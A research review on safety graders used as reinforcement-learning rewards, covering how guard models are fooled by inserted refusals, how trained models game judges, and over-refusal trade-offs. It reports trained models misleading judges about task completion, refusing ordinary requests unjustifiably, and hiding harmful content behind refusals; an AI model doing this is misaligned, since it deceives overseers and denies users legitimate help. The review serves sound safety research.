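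The imbalance comes from how developers build these sets. They often collect harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without safety training, which comply. A guard that treats every refusal as harmless is therefore right about every refusal in WildGuardMix, so its training doesn't correct this shortcut.

To measure the effect, Feng and colleagues inserted three short refusals, one at a time, into each of 282 harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They counted a failure if at least one refusal changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

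| Guard | Failures with a refusal | Failures with a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

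These are shares of all the harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard-7B caught 67.4% of all the harmful responses before the change, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

The two Nemotron guards were trained on the Aegis2 dataset or a version of it. Its creators had added 5,200 safe responses that explain a danger, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation elsewhere. For these guards, a refusal had little more effect than a neutral sentence. This fits the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways and nobody trained the same guard on both kinds of data. GLiGuard, a small classifier trained on WildGuard's training data, may share WildGuard's weakness, but this study did not include GLiGuard.

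Smaller guards usually did worse. Feng and colleagues compared a small and a large version of three guards on two test sets, with the refusal in three different positions. On average, the small version's failure rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for GuardReasoner, 7.0 for Qwen3Guard and 7.5 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 1B caught only 48.7% of the harmful responses in one test set before the refusal was added. In its worst result, the refusal reversed about four in five of those correct verdicts, a failure rate of 39.1% across all the harmful responses. Reasoning in writing before giving a verdict did not reliably protect GuardReasoner.

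Whether the trained model gains by hiding harmful content behind a refusal depends on the rest of the reward. If the reward is only the guard's verdict, the model gains nothing, because a plain refusal already earns the maximum. If a second grader rewards helpfulness, a response whose hidden content satisfies that grader and still passes the guard will score higher than a plain refusal.

Qwen3Guard's separate refusal label, which the Qwen team used to penalise refusals, offers only partial protection. When an inserted refusal changed Qwen3Guard-8B's harm verdict, it also made the guard label the response a refusal in only 18.6% of cases. In most of the other cases, a harmful response would presumably escape both the refusal penalty and the harm penalty.

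### A repair without retraining

Developers can remove much of this weakness from a finished guard. For each guard, Feng and colleagues collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal had fooled it. They used these cases to find the internal components (attention heads and neurons) that contribute to the shortcut, then switched them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of a guard's components.

The repair reduced the mean failure rate across seven guards in the test above from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for harmful responses barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals. The repair also worked on two other test sets and on refusals in positions that the researchers had not used to find the components. It worked less well on GuardReasoner-1B, which still failed 11.7% of the time.

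A developer has to know about a flaw before making such a repair. Refusal language is now a known weakness, but a training run could still find one that nobody has tested for.

### The same kind of test on prompted judges

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested guards and prompted judges on the same 600 responses, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added fixed text before or after each response. Six of their nine additions were meant to make harmful responses seem safe. For each grader, the table shows the largest share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that any one of the six reversed. The last column shows how often the grader's verdicts differed when it scored identical text three times.

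| Grader | Verdicts reversed | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

One guard model is near the top of the table and the other is at the bottom. The prompted judges are just as spread out. (The additions meant to make refusals look dangerous had little effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b too, reversing at most 1.2% of its verdicts.)

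The two rows for GPT-4o-mini differ only in the grading instructions. Both sets included an instruction to ignore tone, and the general rubric also included a warning that a response might begin with a refusal and then supply harmful detail. The other rubric, which was shorter and limited grading to whether specific, actionable harmful content was present, reduced the failure rate more than tenfold. A developer can make such a change to a prompted judge in minutes, but it is hard to tell from reading a prompt how well it will work.

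Zhou and colleagues found that scoring each response three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 4 made the same mistake all three times on 11.9% of harmful responses. Failure rates also varied by subject. The added text that fooled each grader most often never changed that grader's verdict on malware, although there were only 17 malware responses for GPT-4o-mini. On disinformation, it reversed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 33% of Llama Guard 4's. Harmful code may be easier to recognise than harmful prose because prose blends in with the added sentences.

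None of the prompted judges was a frontier model, and the responses came from models two generations old. All the grading cost less than $10, so the test is cheap to repeat on newer graders.

A judge model can be fooled even if it is large. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that large general models could approve responses with no real content, sometimes more often than specialised reward models did. They tested the models on tasks with reference answers, not on judging harm.

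### Unusual text

A grader can also fail because a response is unlike the text it learned from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four safety judges from the literature (Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and a classifier from the HarmBench project). The responses came from four open models given 100 harmful requests, both directly and with several attack methods that can distort responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average.

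Changing the cut-off score would not have fixed this. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's ability to rank harmful responses above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results look worse than ordinary performance would, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This avoided spending the labelling budget on obvious refusals, but it also excluded the easiest cases and any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed.

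Suppose 90% of a model's responses are plain refusals, which a guard always judges correctly, and the rest are difficult responses, which it judges correctly 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but its accuracy in an audit of only the difficult responses would be 55%. The audit therefore doesn't measure how accurate these judges would be over a whole training run.

The share of flagged responses that are actually harmful is more relevant to a tail-risk objective, because flagged responses fill the tail. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful, close to the 19% in the earlier example of a grader with 70% recall and 3% false positives. One reason may be that some attacks sample up to 10,000 responses for a single request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Reinforcement learning also samples many responses.

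On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels, so agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. The audit included no large prompted judge, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

Yang and colleagues also found that judges share some weaknesses but not others when they tested seven safety judges on responses to disguised queries. All seven missed most of the unsafe responses in one unusual format. Only PolyGuard flagged nearly all the safe responses to several role-play prompts, and only YuFeng-XGuard rated a response that glamorised smoking as safe, apparently because the request looked like a harmless translation task.

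### Using the judge as a reward

In all these tests, the responses stayed the same apart from any added text. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied what happens when a model can adapt to its judge (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They used a general preference task, in which the judge scores how well a response carries out the user's instruction. Harmlessness was only one of several lesser criteria.

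They needed a fixed standard to measure gaming, so they treated gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the authority on quality:

1. gpt-oss-120b scored responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.
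3. Each judge supplied the reward for training other models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

If the judge's scores rise during training while gpt-oss-120b's scores fall, the trained model is gaming the judge. The table shows whether this happened with each judge and how closely that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

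| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | gpt-oss-120b's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as gaming set in |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as gaming set in |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In training, the 4B reasoning judge did far better than the 14B judge with rubrics, as graded by gpt-oss-120b, even though the 4B judge looked worst on the fixed test and the 14B judge looked best.

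The fixed test failed to predict this because it averages over ordinary responses, using 738 examples from the same source as the judges' training data. Suppose a judge scores 99% of such responses correctly but gives a 9 to the other 1% because they share some quirk. Its agreement on the test would be excellent. After enough training, however, the model might write almost nothing but responses with that quirk, and the judge would be wrong nearly every time. A second judge that was also wrong 1% of the time, but at random, would do just as well on the fixed test and give the model no consistent mistake to exploit.

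A larger non-reasoning judge generally delayed the gaming and let the trained model improve more before its quality fell, but did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also penalised the trained model for moving away from its starting point, and the gaming appeared at all four penalty strengths they tried.

### Why the smaller judge lasted longer

Writing out reasoning did not by itself stop models from gaming a judge. Liu and colleagues trained other 4B and 8B judges to reason without first imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. On the fixed test, the 4B version scored 85.1, less than a point below the judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with these judges gamed them much as models had gamed the non-reasoning ones.

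The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained three 8B judges on reasoning of different lengths:

| Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement on the fixed test |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Of the models trained with the three judges, those whose judge reasoned most briefly had the worst gaming, and those whose judge reasoned longest received the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b.

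A plausible explanation is that a non-reasoning judge can predict most scores from surface features that usually accompany quality, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. A judge that imitates a stronger model's reasoning first has to work out what the user asked for and whether the response provides it, so a response must pass those checks to get an undeserved score.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, and a less favorable one also fits the results. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its blind spots. Both models would then give high scores to a response that exploits a shared blind spot, so the gaming would look like improvement.

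Rubrics did not stop the 14B judge from being gamed, even though gpt-oss-120b wrote separate criteria for each instruction. They raised an untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added less than two points for the trained judge. A rubric lists what a good response should contain, but the judge still has to recognise whether a response meets the criteria or only appears to. The gaming may have continued because the 14B judge had to do this without intermediate reasoning.

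This result is a reason to doubt that written criteria will make a judge robust. But it is not a direct test of OpenAI's rule-based rewards, because the 14B judge read all the criteria at once and gave one overall score.

### High scores from stronger judges

By gpt-oss-120b's scores, the models trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to mislead the judge about what the task required and how well it had done. All 100 responses used this strategy, which included refusing ordinary requests without justification.

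gpt-oss-120b gave these responses high scores, although its instructions told it to check for text designed to win a high score and to mark such text down. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to target this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where it compared two responses instead of scoring one. The 8B model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama-3.1-8B model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, also relied on misleading output and scored 86.2% on those technical prompts, almost level with o3.

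The reasoning judges therefore also led to a kind of gaming that two stronger models failed to recognise. A developer who used either model to check the results would have seen a large improvement. Both models date from 2025, and the study doesn't show whether later frontier models would notice the problem.

A harm reward measures something narrower than the overall quality of a response, which may leave less room for this kind of deception. However, a grader that checks only for harm will pass an unjustified refusal without being deceived.

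### Does a larger judge resist better?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges of several sizes on school maths. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key. Wang had the correct answers and could count how many wrong solutions each judge accepted. The results below are for a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems at the start.

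| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Test problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Among the Qwen judges, the larger ones made fewer mistakes at the start and the trained model fooled them less. Across model families, size was a poor predictor of reliability. OLMo-2-7B and the 3B Qwen judge made mistakes at almost the same rate at the start and ended up about equally unreliable. Initial accuracy was therefore a better predictor than size here, but an imperfect one, since Llama-3.1-8B started at a similar level and ended up more reliable.

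When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the model still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps. The fall to 9% therefore came from training against the weakest judge.

Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were fluent but wrong, with no obvious trick. In one, a model added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the solution. A harm grader could fail similarly when the danger of a response depends on facts the grader can't check, such as whether technical instructions would work.

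### Which flaws does training find?

A flaw in a grader affects training only if the trained model happens to write responses that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a quantity called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $p$ is the share of them with a particular flaw, and $a$ is the share of those flawed responses that the judge accepts. Exposure is the number of flawed responses that earn a reward in each step.

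Suppose a run uses 256 responses per step, and the judge accepts one kind of bad response 90% of the time. If the model writes that kind once in 2,000 attempts, its exposure (the expected number accepted per step) is about 0.12. The judge accepts a second kind only 20% of the time, but the model writes it in 5% of its responses, so its exposure is 2.56. The model will probably learn the second kind first, even though a test of the judge alone would make the first look far more serious.

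Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with seven judges. In 12 of their 36 main runs, the trained model learned to exploit at least one flaw. In all 12, it first learned to exploit the flaw with the highest exposure, whereas the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. The trained model exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% in one.

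Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The group comparison in GRPO helps explain why. If one response in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is about 2.6. If six get a reward of 1, each has an advantage of only about 0.6. Fooling the judge therefore influences training most when few other responses succeed. For a harm reward combined with a helpfulness score, this suggests that gaming is more likely on difficult borderline requests than on requests the model can easily answer well.

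Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the 14 flaws that Lyu and colleagues studied, so they had to add examples through fine-tuning before the training began. Without those examples, the model exploited none of the flaws within 300 steps. Liu and colleagues trained for longer, and the misleading strategy in their experiment became effective only after several hundred steps.

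Harm rewards may start from a worse position than maths rewards. A safety-trained model already writes many refusals and warnings, so it could mix refusals with harmful content far more often than a maths model gives a meaningless answer. None of these studies measured how often this happens. A developer could estimate the rate before training by sampling responses to the training prompts, having people label them, and counting the harmful ones that the grader passes. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples from each starting model to estimate how often it produced each flaw.

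## How do models trained against each kind of grader behave?

Training against either kind of grader can make a model much safer. How often the model then over-refuses seems to depend more on the rest of the reward than on the kind of grader that scores harm. No published study appears to have trained the same model on the same harmful prompts once with a prompted judge and once with a guard model, changing nothing else. Most of the evidence comes from separate projects that used different models, prompts and ways of counting harm. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a direct comparison.

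### Rule-based rewards against human labels

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size, all trained by reinforcement learning:

- The helpful-only model used the helpfulness reward model alone.
- The human-label model had a reward model that also learned from safety ratings. Experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7.
- The rule-based model used the helpfulness reward model plus the rule-based reward, with the largest grader.

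Members of the research team then rated the models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Responses without disallowed content | Allowed requests not refused | F1 of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human-label | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The headline F1 of 97.1 combines the two rates in the table, not precision and recall.

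The safety rates look high partly because most of the test requests were harmless. The evaluators classed 283 requests as allowed and 70 as ones to refuse, and judging by the published standard errors, the safety rate seems to cover both groups. If so, the rule-based model gave about 10 unsafe responses. If all 10 were answers to harmful requests, it failed on about one in seven of those requests, compared with almost one in three for the helpful-only model.

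The rule-based model's F1 is 1.3 points above the helpful-only model's, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so that lead could be chance. Its 5.4-point lead over the human-label model is much less likely to be. But F1 weights a needless refusal as heavily as a harmful response. The human-label model ranks last on F1, although it was the only model with no unsafe responses. A developer most concerned with rare but severe harms might well prefer that model.

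The models also differed in more than the grader's score. Fine-tuning on ideal responses before reinforcement learning contributed to the rule-based model's safety too. In tests on a smaller model, skipping this fine-tuning left the model safe but more prone to over-refuse, and dropping the helpfulness score on the safety prompts also raised over-refusal slightly.

Raising the proportion of training prompts that should be refused made the model safer but also more prone to over-refuse. Adding the rule-based reward to the overcautious human-label reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

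### A guard model as the reward

The two rewards that the Qwen team tried on Qwen3-4B, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, both relied on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. To earn the guard-only reward, the model needed a "safe" label for its reasoning as well as its answer. The combined, or hybrid, reward also used a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

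The top branch caps the reward for an unsafe response at −10, so a response with a helpfulness score $h$ of 3 still gets −10. If $h$ is already lower, such as −12, the reward stays at −12. The middle branch caps the reward for a refusal at −5, which usually places it above an unsafe response and below a real answer. The last branch gives any other response its helpfulness score.

The refusal cap applies to harmful requests as well as allowed ones. All the training prompts were harmful, so the model could earn a high reward only by writing a safe response that the guard did not class as a refusal, such as a redirection to a legitimate alternative. OpenAI's safe-completion training has a similar aim, but Qwen uses a refusal label instead of a severity score.

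The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. That left 6,700 examples for the model's ordinary mode and 13,700 for its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. The team had WildGuard and a large prompted judge, Qwen3-235B, rate the results to avoid using the training grader as the evaluator.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
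|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary, guard only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking, guard only | 100% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only model's 96.6% refusal rate doesn't separate harmful prompts from benign ones. If the rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%.

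But the model had not learned to refuse everything. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, fell by only one point in ordinary mode, and its scores on maths and science questions hardly changed. The benign prompts in the safety test come from a dataset of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, so the model had probably learned to refuse anything that resembled its training prompts.

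In thinking mode, the hybrid reward lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%. The guard-only model's accuracy fell less, to 53.1%.

Training on a guard-only reward doesn't always make a model refuse almost everything. *Don't Walk the Line (2025)*, which concerns models that run behind a safety filter, describes training several models on guard feedback alone. The small one did end up refusing almost everything, but larger ones improved even without a helpfulness model, at least according to a language-model judge.

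Later work still uses a guard model as the grader but changes the reward formula. In *ThinkSafe (2026)*, the reward is the guard's probability of "safe", plus a point for correctly formatted reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning (2026)* follows the style of OpenAI's rule-based rewards but uses Qwen3Guard as the grader. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a merely sensitive prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 points and complying earns another 1.0, so most of the available reward depends on not refusing.

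### What changes when the reward measures severity

In OpenAI's safe-completion experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. They changed the safety training and kept the model and most of the other training the same. One model learned to either refuse or comply. The other was trained on the safe-completion reward, which multiplies safety by helpfulness, and its initial fine-tuning also taught it to give partial answers.

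A reasoning model then graded four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably mild.

The safe-completion model's unsafe responses were less severe, with fewer rated "moderate" or "high". The judge rated severity by the potential harm and its likelihood, without seeing the content policy. Severity matters for a tail-risk objective because two models with the same failure rate can have very different worst cases.

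On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the increase on malicious requests comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative can score 3, so a model that learns to add advice or alternatives will score higher. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model was as safe as the comparison model and about half a point more helpful.

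Outside reviewers reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared the models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

| | Refuse-or-comply training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Response judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |

(The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties.) The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

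OpenAI also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Among their unsafe responses on biological risks, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high severity. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the effect of the reward. But the models in that pair differed in both reward and fine-tuning, and comparing them doesn't show whether a small guard model with a severity score would have worked as well.

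### Different verdicts on the same responses

A model's safety rate can depend heavily on the grader. OpenAI and the Qwen team each had a large grader and a guard model rate the same responses. OpenAI took 790 harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and used Llama Guard 2 as the guard model, which has 8 billion parameters according to *TRACE*. The table shows the share of responses each grader rated safe, with Qwen3-4B in ordinary mode.

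| Trained model | Large grader | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, helpful-only | 69.3% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI, human-label | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| OpenAI, rule-based | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, guard only | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% |

The guards may simply have missed harm. In the refusal tests by Feng and colleagues, WildGuard caught about 67% of unaltered harmful responses. It flagged 35.3% of Qwen3-4B's responses before training. If it caught the same share of harmful responses there, about 52% of the model's responses would have been harmful, almost exactly the large judge's figure. The match could be a coincidence, but WildGuard's miss rate in those tests is enough to explain the whole gap.

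They can't explain the gap after hybrid training, when WildGuard flagged 1.9% and Qwen3-235B flagged 13.5%. By the same calculation, WildGuard's figure implies that under 3% were harmful. One possibility is that training against one guard removed only the kinds of harm that guards recognise. Another is that the model now wrote many borderline answers, which Qwen3-235B counted as unsafe and WildGuard did not.

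OpenAI's results offer some evidence that rules matter. A third grader, a moderation classifier that OpenAI had trained, passed 73.7% of the helpful-only model's responses. This is much closer to the large grader's 69.3% than to Llama Guard 2's 85.7%, as we would expect if OpenAI's two graders shared a stricter standard. The test is imperfect because the researchers had also used the classifier to select the prompts.

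The large grader could also be wrong, and a rough calculation from the human evaluation suggests that it may have flagged too many WildChat responses. That evaluation combined 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, with about 155 WildChat prompts. People judged about 22 of the helpful-only model's responses unsafe. If all of those were responses to WildChat prompts, the unsafe rate on WildChat was about 14%, which matches Llama Guard 2's rate and is less than half the large grader's 30.7%. However, the human evaluation used a much smaller sample, and the researchers may have selected its WildChat prompts slightly differently.

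Human labels can help show which grader is right when two disagree. Lee and colleagues collected some at the end of two runs that used Jev's probability as the harm reward. Among responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". By this measure, most of the disagreement came from Qwen3Guard, the stricter grader, flagging acceptable text. At least one of the two annotators called the response harmful in 33.3% of cases. If the same pattern held for Qwen's hybrid model, most of the gap between its two safety scores would come from one grader being stricter, but nobody has published human labels for those responses.

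Larger judges missed most of the remaining harm. Jev confidently passed 10 responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both far newer and stronger than the judges in most of these studies, each caught one of them. Ten responses are too few for a reliable rate, and the annotators often disagreed about such cases.

Graders don't always diverge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared Llama Guard 3, GPT-6 and human annotators on Qwen3-8B, before training and after eight kinds of safety training. Their measure averages harmful response rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate on a fourth, and lower is better:

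| Version of Qwen3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-6 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 19.6% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 15.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-6 differed by at most 2.3 points on any version, much less than the gaps of 12 to 17 points above. Averages can match even when verdicts on individual responses differ.

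The contrast may come from the kind of response being graded. In the table of OpenAI and Qwen models, the graders agreed almost perfectly on the Qwen model that refused nearly everything. Chen and colleagues' method likewise rewarded only safety on harmful prompts, and also trained the model to imitate safe reference responses. Plain refusals should be easy to grade. The hybrid reward penalised refusals and so encouraged partial answers, and graders may differ on how much detail makes these unsafe. If so, the rewards that best prevent over-refusal also produce the responses for which the choice of evaluator matters most.

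Comparing results from separate projects can't show which kind of grader is better. OpenAI's model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.3% for safety and Qwen's model trained with a hybrid reward scored 98.1%, but the prompts and standards differed, and the Qwen model scored 86.5% under a stricter evaluator. Each project can show that its own reward improved its own model if the same evaluator rated the responses before and after training.

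### The closest direct comparisons

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts with several rewards, including one from a prompted judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one from a guard model (WildGuard). Each cell gives the results of two runs that differ only in random seed.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Wins against the starting model |
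|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 or 1 | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
| WildGuard, probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
| Jev, 0 or 1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Jev, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev, probability, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

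Training against either the prompted judge or the guard cut successful attacks to a small fraction of the original rate. The models trained with WildGuard gave more helpful answers, but their over-refusal rates differed by almost 40 points between two runs of the same setup. With that much variation, two runs per grader are too few to establish a difference in over-refusal.

The two setups differed in more than the grader. GPT-4o-mini gave a verdict of 0 or 1, while WildGuard gave a probability. On benign and borderline prompts, Jev scored refusals in the GPT-4o-mini runs, and WildGuard scored them in the WildGuard runs.

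The form of the score matters because of how GRPO learns. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the probability that a single response is safe. With eight responses and $p$ at 0.5, more than 99% of groups are mixed. At 0.05, only 34% are. A 0-or-1 reward therefore teaches the model least on the prompts that it nearly always answers harmfully, as well as on those it already handles safely. In Lee and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini runs, 87–88% of the groups for harmful prompts provided no signal. A prompted judge that reported probabilities, as OpenAI's rule-based grader does, would not have had this handicap.

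Two pairs of rows in the table compare graders that give the same kind of score. When both graders gave 0 or 1, training with GPT-4o-mini led to fewer successful attacks than training with Jev. When both gave probabilities, training with WildGuard worked about as well as training with Jev, or better, on the same test. Neither pair compares a prompted judge with a guard, and the results don't transfer reliably between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with GPT-4o-mini reduced successful attacks only from 24.0% to 17.0% and 19.7%, while training with Jev's probability reduced them to about 5%.

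Including a helpfulness score in the reward made a more consistent difference than the choice of grader. Of the Llama models in the table, only those rewarded for helpfulness on benign prompts beat the starting model on ordinary instructions, and they also had the lowest attack rates.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether training shifted harm toward responses that each grader missed. They measured the share of responses to harmful prompts that the reward grader confidently passed but a separate grader classified as harmful. In the main Jev run with probabilities, this share fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, with Qwen3Guard as the separate grader. When they rounded Jev's scores to 0 or 1, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, even though the HarmBench results had improved. It also rose with GPT-4o-mini, but the increase was not statistically significant.

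With WildGuard as the reward, the separate graders gave different results. Qwen3Guard's labels showed no change in the rate of harmful responses, while gpt-oss-120b's showed a rise in both runs, including a significant one from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Feng and colleagues found this weakness in WildGuard on fixed text, and it apparently also occurred in training. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no problem. Nobody has confirmed with human labels that these responses were harmful.

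A plain refusal would have passed WildGuard on those prompts, so it is unclear why the model learned to mix refusals with harmful content. The model may have carried over a habit of answering from benign and borderline prompts, where the same run penalised refusals.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard model's verdicts with detailed written criteria as rewards for training models to use tools safely. Both rewards were tested with the same 2,353 tasks and GRPO method. The guard reward was 1 or −1, depending on Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict. For the criteria reward, GPT-5.1 wrote a checklist for each task before training, covering tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. The table shows the average failure rate on four safety tests.

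| Trained model | Before | Guard reward | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
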